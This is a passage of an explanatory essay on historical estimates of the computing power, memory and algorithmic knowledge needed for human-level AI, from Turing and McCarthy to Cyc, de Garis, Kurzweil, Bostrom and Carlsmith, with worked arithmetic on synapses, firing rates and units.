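# Estimates of the hardware and software needed for human-level artificial intelligence, from Turing and de Garis to the present

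## What is being estimated

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. Since 1950 researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer it would need, with how much memory, and how much its builders would have to understand about intelligence. Most have reasoned from the human brain, the one system already known to do these tasks. Their estimates of computing power alone range from about 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second. (10^11 is a one followed by eleven zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude.) Ignorance about the brain explains some of the gap. Much of the rest arises because the researchers were answering different questions, about different resources, in units that have no exact conversion.

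The early estimates grew out of a dispute over what was holding AI back. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought that the computers of the day were already adequate and that AI lacked theory, needing a few breakthroughs on the scale of Newton's and Einstein's. His student Hans Moravec disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls trying in the early 1970s to make a mainframe see in stereo and finding it hopelessly slow even for that. He used his first estimate, about 10^12 operations per second for the brain against 10^6 for the machines AI researchers had, to argue that hardware was the bottleneck. Combined with the falling price of computing, such estimates can also be used to predict when affordable machines will match the brain's computing power. The research group AI Impacts notes in *Brain performance in TEPS* that Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil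 and the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom all used their estimates this way. Probably the most thorough study, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), came out of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis put the brain's processing rate at about 10^16 bits per second, which the best supercomputers of 2008 had nearly reached, and argued that researchers still lacked knowledge of how the brain uses its circuits.

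### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Most of the estimates start from the same facts about the brain's anatomy. The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron typically receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a single long extension called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down the axon to its many ends. These ends connect to other neurons at synapses, where the spike can release a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with activity, and neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of such changes.

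The firing rate is the average number of spikes a neuron sends per second. Multiplying it by the number of synapses gives the number of signals arriving at synapses each second, and the quickest brain estimates are based on this number. Carlsmith lists several things this calculation leaves out, namely chemicals that diffuse to whole groups of cells, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and signalling by glia, the brain's other cells, which are about as numerous as neurons.

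### Four quantities

Running compute is the computing power needed to operate a finished system at human speed. A computer with a hundredth of that power could in principle run the same program, but it would take a hundred seconds to do what a person does in one. The usual measure of running compute today is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one floating-point operation (a FLOP) is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs around 10^14 of these operations per second.

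Even a fast machine can fail if it has too little memory. Moravec concluded early on that he needed enormously more speed and memory. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), a published debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he estimated that intuitive, unconscious thought needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes (trillions of bytes) of accumulated knowledge. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich in which memory was the first limit. Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program used extra computation to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

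Moving data is a further problem. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, found that the amount of working memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while the time needed to fetch data from that memory took 18.9 years to fall by the same factor. Carlsmith deliberately leaves these constraints out. His estimates assume as much memory and communication as the arithmetic needs, so a real computer that matches his FLOP/s figure may not be enough.

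Training compute is the total number of operations needed to train a system, measured in FLOP, whereas running compute is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Most current AI systems learn through a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a program until its results improve. This can take far more computation than using the trained program. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that classifies images. Classifying one image takes about 10^10 FLOP, while training the program took about 10^19, a billion times as much. A computer that delivered 10^15 FLOP/s could therefore classify 100,000 images every second but would have needed nearly three hours to train the program. Similarly, a computer could be powerful enough to run a system with human abilities but far too slow to train it. Training compute still depends on running compute, because training a system involves running it many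 times. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself.

The last quantity, algorithmic knowledge, has no unit. It is whatever the builders must know about how intelligence works to write, grow or train the system. Even people who made bold hardware forecasts granted that it was separate from hardware. De Garis wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) that speed and size are necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. He expected molecular-scale instruments to supply the missing neuroscience. Better instruments might not be enough. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied analogues of standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in it. The methods found interesting structure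 in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

To some extent a builder can substitute one of these quantities for another. Training is the clearest case, since it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a similar trade-off in brain modelling. Modelling individual molecules takes vastly more computing than modelling whole brain regions, but it relies mostly on basic mechanics, which physicists understand well, whereas modelling regions requires understanding what each one does. So any hardware estimate depends on an assumption about the quality of the software, whether or not the estimator states it.

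### Why the units convert only roughly

When Moravec was writing, computer speed was commonly measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a computer's program, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program if the last result was zero. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rated the brain at 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second. This doesn't convert to a fixed number of FLOP/s, because one floating-point multiplication could take several instructions on an early computer, while later processors complete several floating-point operations in one clock cycle. Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two measures across several decades of computers and found that they rise together, but that the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS varies by a factor of at least a hundred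 across machines.

Bits per second, the unit de Garis used, counts something smaller. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a bit flip is a change from one to the other. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes a long series of elementary steps on individual bits, so a computer that flips 10^16 bits per second performs far fewer than 10^16 FLOP/s. With brains the conversion is worse than rough, because it depends on how much work one thinks a synapse does when a spike arrives. Three of the estimates in Carlsmith's survey of the literature show how far apart the answers are:

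- Robert Freitas (1996) counted one bit per spike at each synapse, then divided by the 64 bits of a supercomputer's number format to get FLOP/s. A spike at a synapse comes to a sixty-fourth of a FLOP.
- Max Tegmark (2017) counted it as one FLOP.
- Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) counted at least 50, because he included the way the signal rises and fades over time and the cost of learning.

That is a spread of more than three thousand before anyone has disagreed about how many synapses there are or how often neurons fire.

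Later compilers have sometimes treated different units as the same. Sandberg and Bostrom's table of earlier estimates lists Kurzweil's figure in FLOP/s, though he gave it in "calculations per second". The same table puts a 2006 estimate by Jack Tuszynski, who counted changes of state in microtubules (protein filaments inside cells), at 10^28 FLOP/s; Carlsmith gives the same estimate as 10^21. A tenfold difference between two estimates in different units is therefore almost meaningless, and even a millionfold difference, though probably meaningful, is worth checking against what each author counted.

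### Copying, matching and the minimum

Even with the units straight, "how much computing power does human-level AI need?" can mean at least three things.

Whole brain emulation aims to copy a particular brain by scanning it and having a computer simulate its parts and their interactions closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. The builders need a complete enough record of the parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but they do not need to know why the arrangement is intelligent. The drawback is that the computer has to simulate every detail that turns out to matter.

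One might instead want only to match what the brain can do, as Carlsmith does. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. The machine can use any method and need not be conscious. He looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any task a human brain can.

The third possibility is the minimum, the smallest amount of computing that could do those tasks with the best possible program. Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between "enough" and "minimum". If a brick bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough to build a bridge there, and the minimum is no higher. But you can't tell how much lower the minimum might be from studying one bridge, without working out the limits of bridge-building. And if the existing bridge is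 made of steel, there is no definite number of bricks it is "equivalent" to until you say what you want the bricks to do. Carlsmith thinks talk of the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s has the same problem.

Inferences between the three therefore work in only one direction. If a faithful copy of a brain would run on 10^18 FLOP/s, then 10^18 is enough to match its abilities, and the minimum is at most 10^18. But even if a faithful copy had to track individual proteins, and so needed 10^26, some other design might do the same tasks on a desktop computer. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's study, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. If he is right, the brain is better evidence about the minimum than the bridge analogy suggests, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

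The 2007 book *Beyond AI* gives three figures that fit these questions fairly well, in a passage published by the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with future technology. Simulating the brain at the level of firing neurons takes 10^16 operations per second, a figure the book associates with Kurzweil. Performing the brain's functions with more economical methods takes about 10^13.5, following Moravec. The third figure is 10^11, the speed of a top desktop computer in 2007, and it represents the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that existing machines were already adequate. This last figure is the book's interpretation of his opinion and is not based on a calculation. The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, but all three could be true at once, because simulating neurons might take 10^16 operations per second even if a clever enough program could manage with 10^11.

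Authors switch between asking how much computing power is necessary and how much is enough. Moravec labelled a chart of brains and computers with the power of the smallest general-purpose computer "needed to mimic their behavior", which describes a minimum. But he compared part of the eye with existing vision programs that did a similar job, then scaled up. At best, this shows how much power would be enough with programs about as efficient as those.

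The program that needs the least computing power to do everything a person does may be mathematically possible but one that no engineer would think of and no feasible training run would reach. Carlsmith therefore lists separately the computing power required by systems that people could find. That figure could be much higher than the minimum, and estimating it requires knowing which kinds of training and engineering produce which kinds of system, which can't be learned from counting neurons.

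## Programs written by hand, from Turing to Cyc

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. He wanted to run the experiment at the end of the century and thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". Engineers would have to improve the machines too, but he doubted that this would cause a delay. Passing the game is different from reaching human-level AI. A program might converse convincingly but be unable to do much else, and an intelligent machine might fail, as McCarthy pointed out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), because it knew too little about people to imitate one.

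### Turing's billion digits

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he leaned towards the low end. He guessed that most of this storage held visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction. He would therefore have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, or half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He considered 10^7 bits, a hundredth of what he thought the game might need, practicable with the techniques of 1950.

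Turing worried less about speed. The parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought this margin would cover losses of speed elsewhere. But the brain has some 10^11 neurons working at the same time, and a thousandfold advantage per part doesn't make up for that if the computer carries out its instructions one after another. This doesn't prove Turing wrong, because he wanted a machine to play the imitation game and didn't need it to simulate every neuron, but it leaves his confidence about speed with little support.

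He then estimated the labour. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, and he worked out that about sixty people could finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The sum is

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

Turing based this estimate on his storage estimate. He supposed that people would fill the store by hand, and divided its size by his own rate of output. The total, 3,000 person-years, is large but not absurd for a government. (If the workers took weekends and holidays off and worked 250 days a year, he would need about eighty of them.) The estimate is doubtful because the programmers would have to know what to write, and Turing allowed no time for finding out how a mind works.

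Turing wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers might write only the initial state and teach the machine the rest. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program because there was so little of it. He assumed that educating this "child machine" would take about as much work as educating a human child.

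Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change that would fix it.

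The machine could learn partly from rewards and punishments, which would make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing argued that each of these signals gives the pupil at most one bit of information if the teacher communicates in no other way. Filling 10^9 bits would therefore take at least a billion signals, or more than thirty years at one a second. He wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language as well. He had taught a simple child machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

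Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference, with most of its store filled with definitions and propositions. McCarthy's programme, and later Cyc, were much closer to the second design. Researchers who had machines learn from data, rather than writing the rules by hand, were closer to the first.

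### McCarthy, Minsky and the missing ideas

McCarthy took the lead in writing the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, for which he proposed the name "artificial intelligence". *John McCarthy* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, quotes the proposal's central conjecture that one can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If so, the main work of AI is to find those descriptions.

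In a lecture draft, McCarthy (1989) remarked that Turing had died before computers were good enough to do much AI. But in 2007 he said that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". That puts the threshold at about 1977, when the computers available to AI researchers ran at roughly a million instructions per second. Moravec's later figure for the brain is a hundred million times higher.

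McCarthy argued that a program's abilities match the mental mechanisms its designers understand. He wrote that computers had plenty of speed and memory, and that they could do some things children learn only as teenagers but still lacked some abilities of two-year-olds. His favourite example was chess, where a computer had to examine about 200 million positions per second to beat a world champion by brute force. People need far less computation, partly because they divide a position into smaller ones and analyse those separately. McCarthy expected that programmers who understood this skill could write equally strong programs that did much less computing. Programs needed the skill more in the board game Go, which they still played very badly in 2007.

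This argument is about the minimum, and we can infer little from it about the programs that people are likely to find. No success by a fast machine could count against McCarthy's view, because he also held that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers must lack understanding.

McCarthy (1973) compared AI theory with genetics before the DNA breakthrough and blamed AI's slow progress mainly on wrong or inadequate ideas about method. He wanted researchers to work out what a program must know about the world before working out how it should search for solutions. The program would hold this knowledge as sentences in a logical language and infer from them what to do.

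Nobody can extrapolate a trend in breakthroughs, so no date follows from this view. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy denied that AI had any equivalent of Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, and wrote that human-level AI might take five years or 500.

McCarthy made the same point with a joke that survives in several versions. Moravec remembered it as "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The version in Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 1978, lists 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The best-sourced version is from a 1977 article, the earliest source Muehlhauser (2016) reported finding in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* In that article, McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and put the requirement at 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the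 Einsteins coming first.

McCarthy may not always have been so cautious. Muehlhauser cites a 1988 book in which Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The joke dates from after that decade.

In a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Marvin Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be "as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. He also said he would bet that the machine, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person. The 704 dates from the mid-1950s, and a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster.

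This claim is weaker than the opinion that *Beyond AI* later attributed to Minsky, that existing machines were adequate. He hedged his claim and conceded that computers were short of memory. Still, it is a better guide to his early views than the notorious 1970 forecast in *Life* magazine, which he denied making, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

McCarthy argued on Minsky's side in the same discussion, but they failed to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs. Pierce called Minsky's predictions nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, agreed that AI lacked ideas but was less sure that it had the hardware. He said that a computer can imitate only what somebody can describe exactly, and that nobody knew the brain's circuitry in detail. He also pointed out that computers do one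 small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's neurons are active at once, and he suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Moravec later went further and argued that raw computing power was the bottleneck.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down by hand the vast stock of common sense he thought an AI system needs. According to a critical history of the project hosted at neonvagabond.xyz, he reached this view after his earlier programs for automated discovery made promising finds but stopped making progress once they had exhausted their rules of thumb.

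There was also a commercial reason. Companies were then buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists, but these failed on anything their builders had not foreseen. MYCIN, a 1970s program, diagnosed blood infections better than practising doctors, but McCarthy noted that it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) opened with McCarthy's remark that researchers only partially understood common-sense facts and methods. Lenat and his colleagues nevertheless wrote that AI researchers had for years understood enough about representing knowledge and reasoning with it, but no one had sat down and done the work. On this view, the field lacked content more than theory. They did not think they needed new hardware either, and considered parallel computers usually a poor alternative to search guided well by knowledge.

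They planned to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, choosing articles as different from one another as possible. For each article, they would enter the facts it stated, move each fact up to the most general concept it was true of, and add whatever the writer had assumed the reader already knew. An entry was a "frame", a record for one concept with named slots for its properties. They expected to have about 10,000 frames, half of them common sense, after covering all 400 types of article. A team of 10 to 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles, copying the most similar existing entry for each and editing it. To enter Britannia metal, for example, they would copy the entry for pewter and change what differed.

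Most articles were a paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed each person would complete one paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, 30,000 paragraphs take 150 person-years, which is the figure they gave. That figure excludes their own, much slower work on the first 400 articles and on the first half of the common-sense knowledge.

In one example, they found six readings of the sentence "Grebes have small wings," each of which needed its own kind of slot. The sentence could mean, among other things, that the wings are short in inches, short for a water bird, or small relative to the grebe's body by the standards of water birds. The article intended the last of these.

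Another example, which they got from McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To follow this, a reader has to infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To explain why he would have heard, the team turned to the publicity that famous people attract, which they traced to the curiosity of people who listen to news and the self-importance of people who pass it on.

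The estimate of 150 person-years depended on articles eventually needing far fewer new common-sense frames. In 1985 an average article still required dozens, but the team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. Over 30,000 articles, that would be 3,000 frames, whereas two dozen per article would make 720,000. The team had some early encouragement when, after moving most of what they knew about irrigation up to a general concept of transporting, they could quickly add evaporation, moving clouds and rain. They said they would rethink the entire project if they could not represent one article of each type after a few years.

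In *CYC*, a midterm report, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might conclude within five years. But the knowledge base kept growing, from about a million rules and assertions in 1994 to about 24.5 million in 2017. The critical history gives totals of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The person-years figure is thirteen times the 1985 estimate, though the comparison is unfair because that estimate covered only data entry for one small encyclopedia.

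Cyc took two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years Turing estimated. His billion binary digits would allow only 33 bits, or about four typed characters, for each of Cyc's 30 million assertions, and few assertions can be that short. So Cyc's staff probably wrote more than the billion digits he thought the imitation game required, but Cyc could not pass for a person.

Cyc could draw conclusions by logical inference from what people had entered. It contained little about how things look, because the founders excluded perceptual knowledge such as visual scenes from the start. Its more important failure was in reading. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues thought that a program could get practically nothing from the raw text of an encyclopedia, so people had to translate it. Lenat (1995) wrote that once people had entered a critical mass of knowledge, Cyc would gather more by understanding language and by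 machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. But in 2007 McCarthy called Cyc's collection of facts "large but spotty" and wrote that programs still did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

Lenat's defence was that someone had to try. He wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun knowing that they had "little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. Decades of work on machine learning and language understanding had convinced him that such systems could not scale up without a large base of knowledge to start from, since people learn new things mostly by relating them to things they already know. This seems a fair reason for starting in 1984, when nobody had a learning program that could do better. It does less to justify the forecasts of 1990 and 1995, which he made after years of seeing how the work went. His premise about learning also turned out to be wrong,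 at least as a general rule, because language models now learn from raw text without a hand-built knowledge base.

### Ideas that needed hardware

Cyc's failure is evidence against Lenat's assumption that AI already had the theory it needed, but not against McCarthy's view. McCarthy attributed the plan of assembling vast knowledge bases to "a few people" and thought, with most of the field, that AI needed new fundamental ideas. He was right, because a phone that runs the programs of 1961 millions of times faster still produces the same answers.

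He was probably wrong to treat ideas and hardware as separate problems, to be solved in that order. The passage from *Beyond AI* that the Foresight Institute published argues that scarce computing power pushed early researchers towards methods that ran quickly on the machines they had. Methods that needed more power were hard even to test. Training the image classifier ResNet-152 took about 10^19 operations, which would have taken about 300,000 years on a 1970s research computer running a million operations per second. A researcher who had thought of ResNet-152 in 1977 could not have found out that it worked, although there may still be a program that would give a 1977 computer human-level abilities.

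## Counting synapses and signals

McCarthy could argue that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough without knowing how fast the brain is. Researchers who use the brain as their yardstick need a number for it, and most of them have found one by multiplying four quantities:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

The estimates of this kind that Carlsmith collected range from about 10^12 to 10^17. He found that the authors disagreed mainly about how many synapses there are and how often signals reach them, and hardly at all about whether the method was sensible. The number of people who have used the method therefore adds little to its credibility, since a flaw in it would make all their estimates wrong.

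### The same answer from different inputs

De Garis assumed that each of 100 billion neurons connects with about ten thousand others, and that each synapse signals at a "maximum rate of about 10 bits per second". His last factor combines the rate of signalling with the content of a signal. If a signal is one bit, each synapse handles ten a second:

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits per second.

Ray Kurzweil had already published almost the same total. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column, assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, and he repeated the sum in a book in 1999:

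10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

De Garis assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil, but a signalling rate per synapse only one-twentieth as high. These differences nearly cancel, so their agreement on 10^16 is a coincidence. At least one of them must be badly wrong about the number of synapses and at least one about the rate. Later measurements suggest that both rates were too high.

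Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, chose 5,000 synapses per neuron, an average of 100 signals a second, and 5 bits per signal:

10^11 × 5 × 10^3 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he rounded down to 10^17. He called the result operations per second, although he had multiplied by bits. He also treated it as close to an upper limit and thought the true value might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer with quieter parts would not need to repeat itself like that.

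In *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, the computer engineer Steve Furber (2004) started from 10^16 signals per second, the same figure as de Garis, and assumed that processing each signal takes 10 computer instructions. That makes 10^17 instructions per second, though he said the processing power needed could only be guessed.

### What neuroscientists have measured

Carlsmith cites Azevedo and colleagues (2009), who counted the cells in adult male brains that test positive for a marker of neurons and found 86 billion, give or take 8 billion. The usual estimate of 100 billion neurons is therefore about 16 per cent too high, but the error is too small to matter in calculations this rough.

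Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers can see them only with an electron microscope, and synapses start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found were between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. Kurzweil used 10^14 and de Garis used 10^15. Estimates from AI Impacts and from Rahul Sarpeshkar fall between 1.8 × 10^14 and 3.2 × 10^14.

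The firing rate has been revised the most. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second in bursts, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these rates may overstate the average, because the usual recording methods tend to pick out active cells. One estimate is that more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

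Peter Lennie (2003) avoided this bias by estimating firing rates from the brain's energy supply, which limits how many spikes there can be because every spike uses energy. Carlsmith reports that Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. When Lennie used parameters that all tended to underestimate the energy a spike uses, he still got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Bostrom's average of 100 would therefore take several times the energy the whole body uses.

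Lennie's figure covers only the cortex, and some cells elsewhere, such as the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, fire much more often. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10 spikes per second. He gave most weight to the energy argument and settled on 0.1 to 1.

De Garis called his figure of 10 a maximum, but a single neuron can fire much faster. An estimate for the whole brain should use the average rate, because most neurons are quiet while a few are firing fast, and 10 is probably at least ten times that average.

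With 10^14 synapses and one signal per second at each, the brain handles 10^14 signals per second. At one bit per signal, this is a hundredth of de Garis's figure. A factor of ten comes from the firing rate, for which the evidence is fairly good. Another factor of ten comes from choosing the low end of the range for synapses, and someone else might reasonably choose a higher number. The table applies the two changes in turn to all four estimates, though the units still differ from row to row.

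| Estimate | Original inputs | One signal per second | Also 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Garis | 10^16 | 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Furber | 10^17 | 10^16 | 10^15 |

De Garis and Kurzweil no longer agree in the middle column. The estimates in the last column differ only in how much each author counted per signal, and those differences can't be resolved using synapse counts or firing rates.

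A hundredfold reduction in the estimate of the brain's processing rate makes little difference to de Garis's larger argument. He expected handheld machines eventually to process 10^40 bits per second, which is 10^24 times the human rate on the higher estimate and 10^26 times on the lower. If anything, the lower estimate supports his claim that knowledge was what was missing, since it means the supercomputers of 2008 had already passed the brain's rate and were still, as he put it, far from intelligent.

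Using the average firing rate assumes that a computer does no work for a synapse when no signal arrives. Some brain simulations work this way, but others update every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith calculates that, with a thousand steps a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, regardless of how often the neurons fired. The older rates look more reasonable if read as time steps per second. Bostrom described his 100 signals per second as equivalent to a time resolution of 10 milliseconds. He thought that 1 millisecond would be fine enough for nearly everything the brain does, and that using it would raise an unoptimised estimate tenfold.

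### How much the brain stores

Memory can be estimated the same way, by multiplying the number of synapses by the number of bits needed to record each one's strength. The number of bits depends on how many different strengths a synapse can reliably take. Of the studies Carlsmith cites, one gives a minimum of 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, and another suggests that some synapses may have only two strengths, which take one bit to record. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold about 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 60 terabytes. Furber allowed a byte (8 bits) for each of 10^15 synapses, which comes to 1,000 terabytes.

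These figures leave out the memory needed to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits. A scheme from Fiala (2007) uses 128 bits per synapse: 48 to identify the synapse, 72 for the neurons on either side, and 8 for its state. Under that scheme, 10^14 synapses need 1,600 terabytes, almost all of it to record connections. Furber pointed out that regularities in the brain's structure might significantly reduce the memory needed.

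Bostrom thought that memory would be less of a problem than speed. Computers had generally had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse in his estimate needed about one byte and handled 100 signals per second. But the argument depends on the firing rate he assumed. At one signal per second, the brain's ratio is about the same as the computer's, and memory should be roughly as hard to supply as speed.

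Two much-quoted estimates of human memory are far from these figures, in opposite directions. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a book published in 1958, supposed that a nerve cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second, and counted each as one bit. He allowed for 10^10 nerve cells and a life of about 2 × 10^9 seconds, or some sixty years. He also assumed that the nervous system never truly forgets anything, so it must have room for everything that ever arrives:

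14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer used people's performance on memory tests to estimate how much they remember. Landauer (1986) complained that the most commonly quoted figure for human memory was just an old estimate of the number of synapses in the cortex. His own estimates were around 10^9 bits, which is also the amount Turing guessed a machine would need for the imitation game.

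The two lifetime totals differ by a factor of nearly 3 × 10^11. Von Neumann's has the brain storing 140 billion bits per second for sixty years, while 10^9 bits over the same period is half a bit per second. Von Neumann was measuring the flow of signals through the nerves. The nerve from each eye has about a million fibres, so by his method a person reading this page takes in 14 million bits per second through each eye. Much of that repeats what neighbouring fibres carry or what the same fibre carried a moment earlier, and by tomorrow the reader will remember a few facts.

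In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle judged von Neumann's figure of 2.8 × 10^20 bits almost certainly too large. Storing that much in 10^14 synapses would require 2.8 million bits per synapse, far more than any estimate Carlsmith cites. If memories are stored mainly as synaptic strengths, the brain probably forgets or discards nearly everything.

Landauer's figure has the opposite problem as a specification for a machine. A test of what people retained from a text or a picture doesn't measure what they needed in order to read or see. He seems to have been aware of this, because he titled a follow-up *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, Landauer (1988). The synapses could hold several hundred thousand times as much as people showed they remembered. Landauer speculated that this excess lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively.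 Some of it may also be redundancy, which is Merkle's objection to counting synapses. For a builder who doesn't know how the brain organises its memories, the synapse count is still the safer guide, and 10^9 bits is at best a hint that a store of facts alone could be much smaller.

### Is a signal one operation?

The last factor in the formula is how much computing it takes to reproduce the effect of one signal. There is a decent argument that one operation is enough. A spike either arrives or it doesn't, so a program can reproduce its effect by adding the synapse's weight to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough for this addition, compared with the 32 bits in a standard floating-point number.

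A spike reaching a real synapse triggers the release of neurotransmitter only some of the time, with a probability that varies from below 10 per cent at some synapses to above 90 per cent at others. Imitating this would probably take little computation, since a computer can easily add random noise, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in some more complicated way.

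Modelling the timing of the effect may take more computation. The voltage rises and fades as channels in the cell membrane open and close. This response lasts about 20 milliseconds and accounts for 40 of the 50 or more operations that Sarpeshkar counted for each signal. Two of the experts Carlsmith asked thought a model could summarise it more simply or leave it out. This choice could therefore change the total by a factor of up to about forty, which is less than the difference between the old and new estimates of firing rates.

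### Computation in the dendrites

The sum so far covers only the arrival of signals and leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. In the simplest model, the neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. This model is called a point neuron because it ignores the neuron's shape and treats dendrites as merely carrying signals to the cell body.

Real dendrites do more than carry signals. Two inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same inputs on separate branches, and some dendrites produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith describes recordings from living animals by Moore and colleagues (2017), in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. The researchers suggested that these spikes might account for most of the brain's energy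 use. Such high energy use would be unlikely if the spikes had no function.

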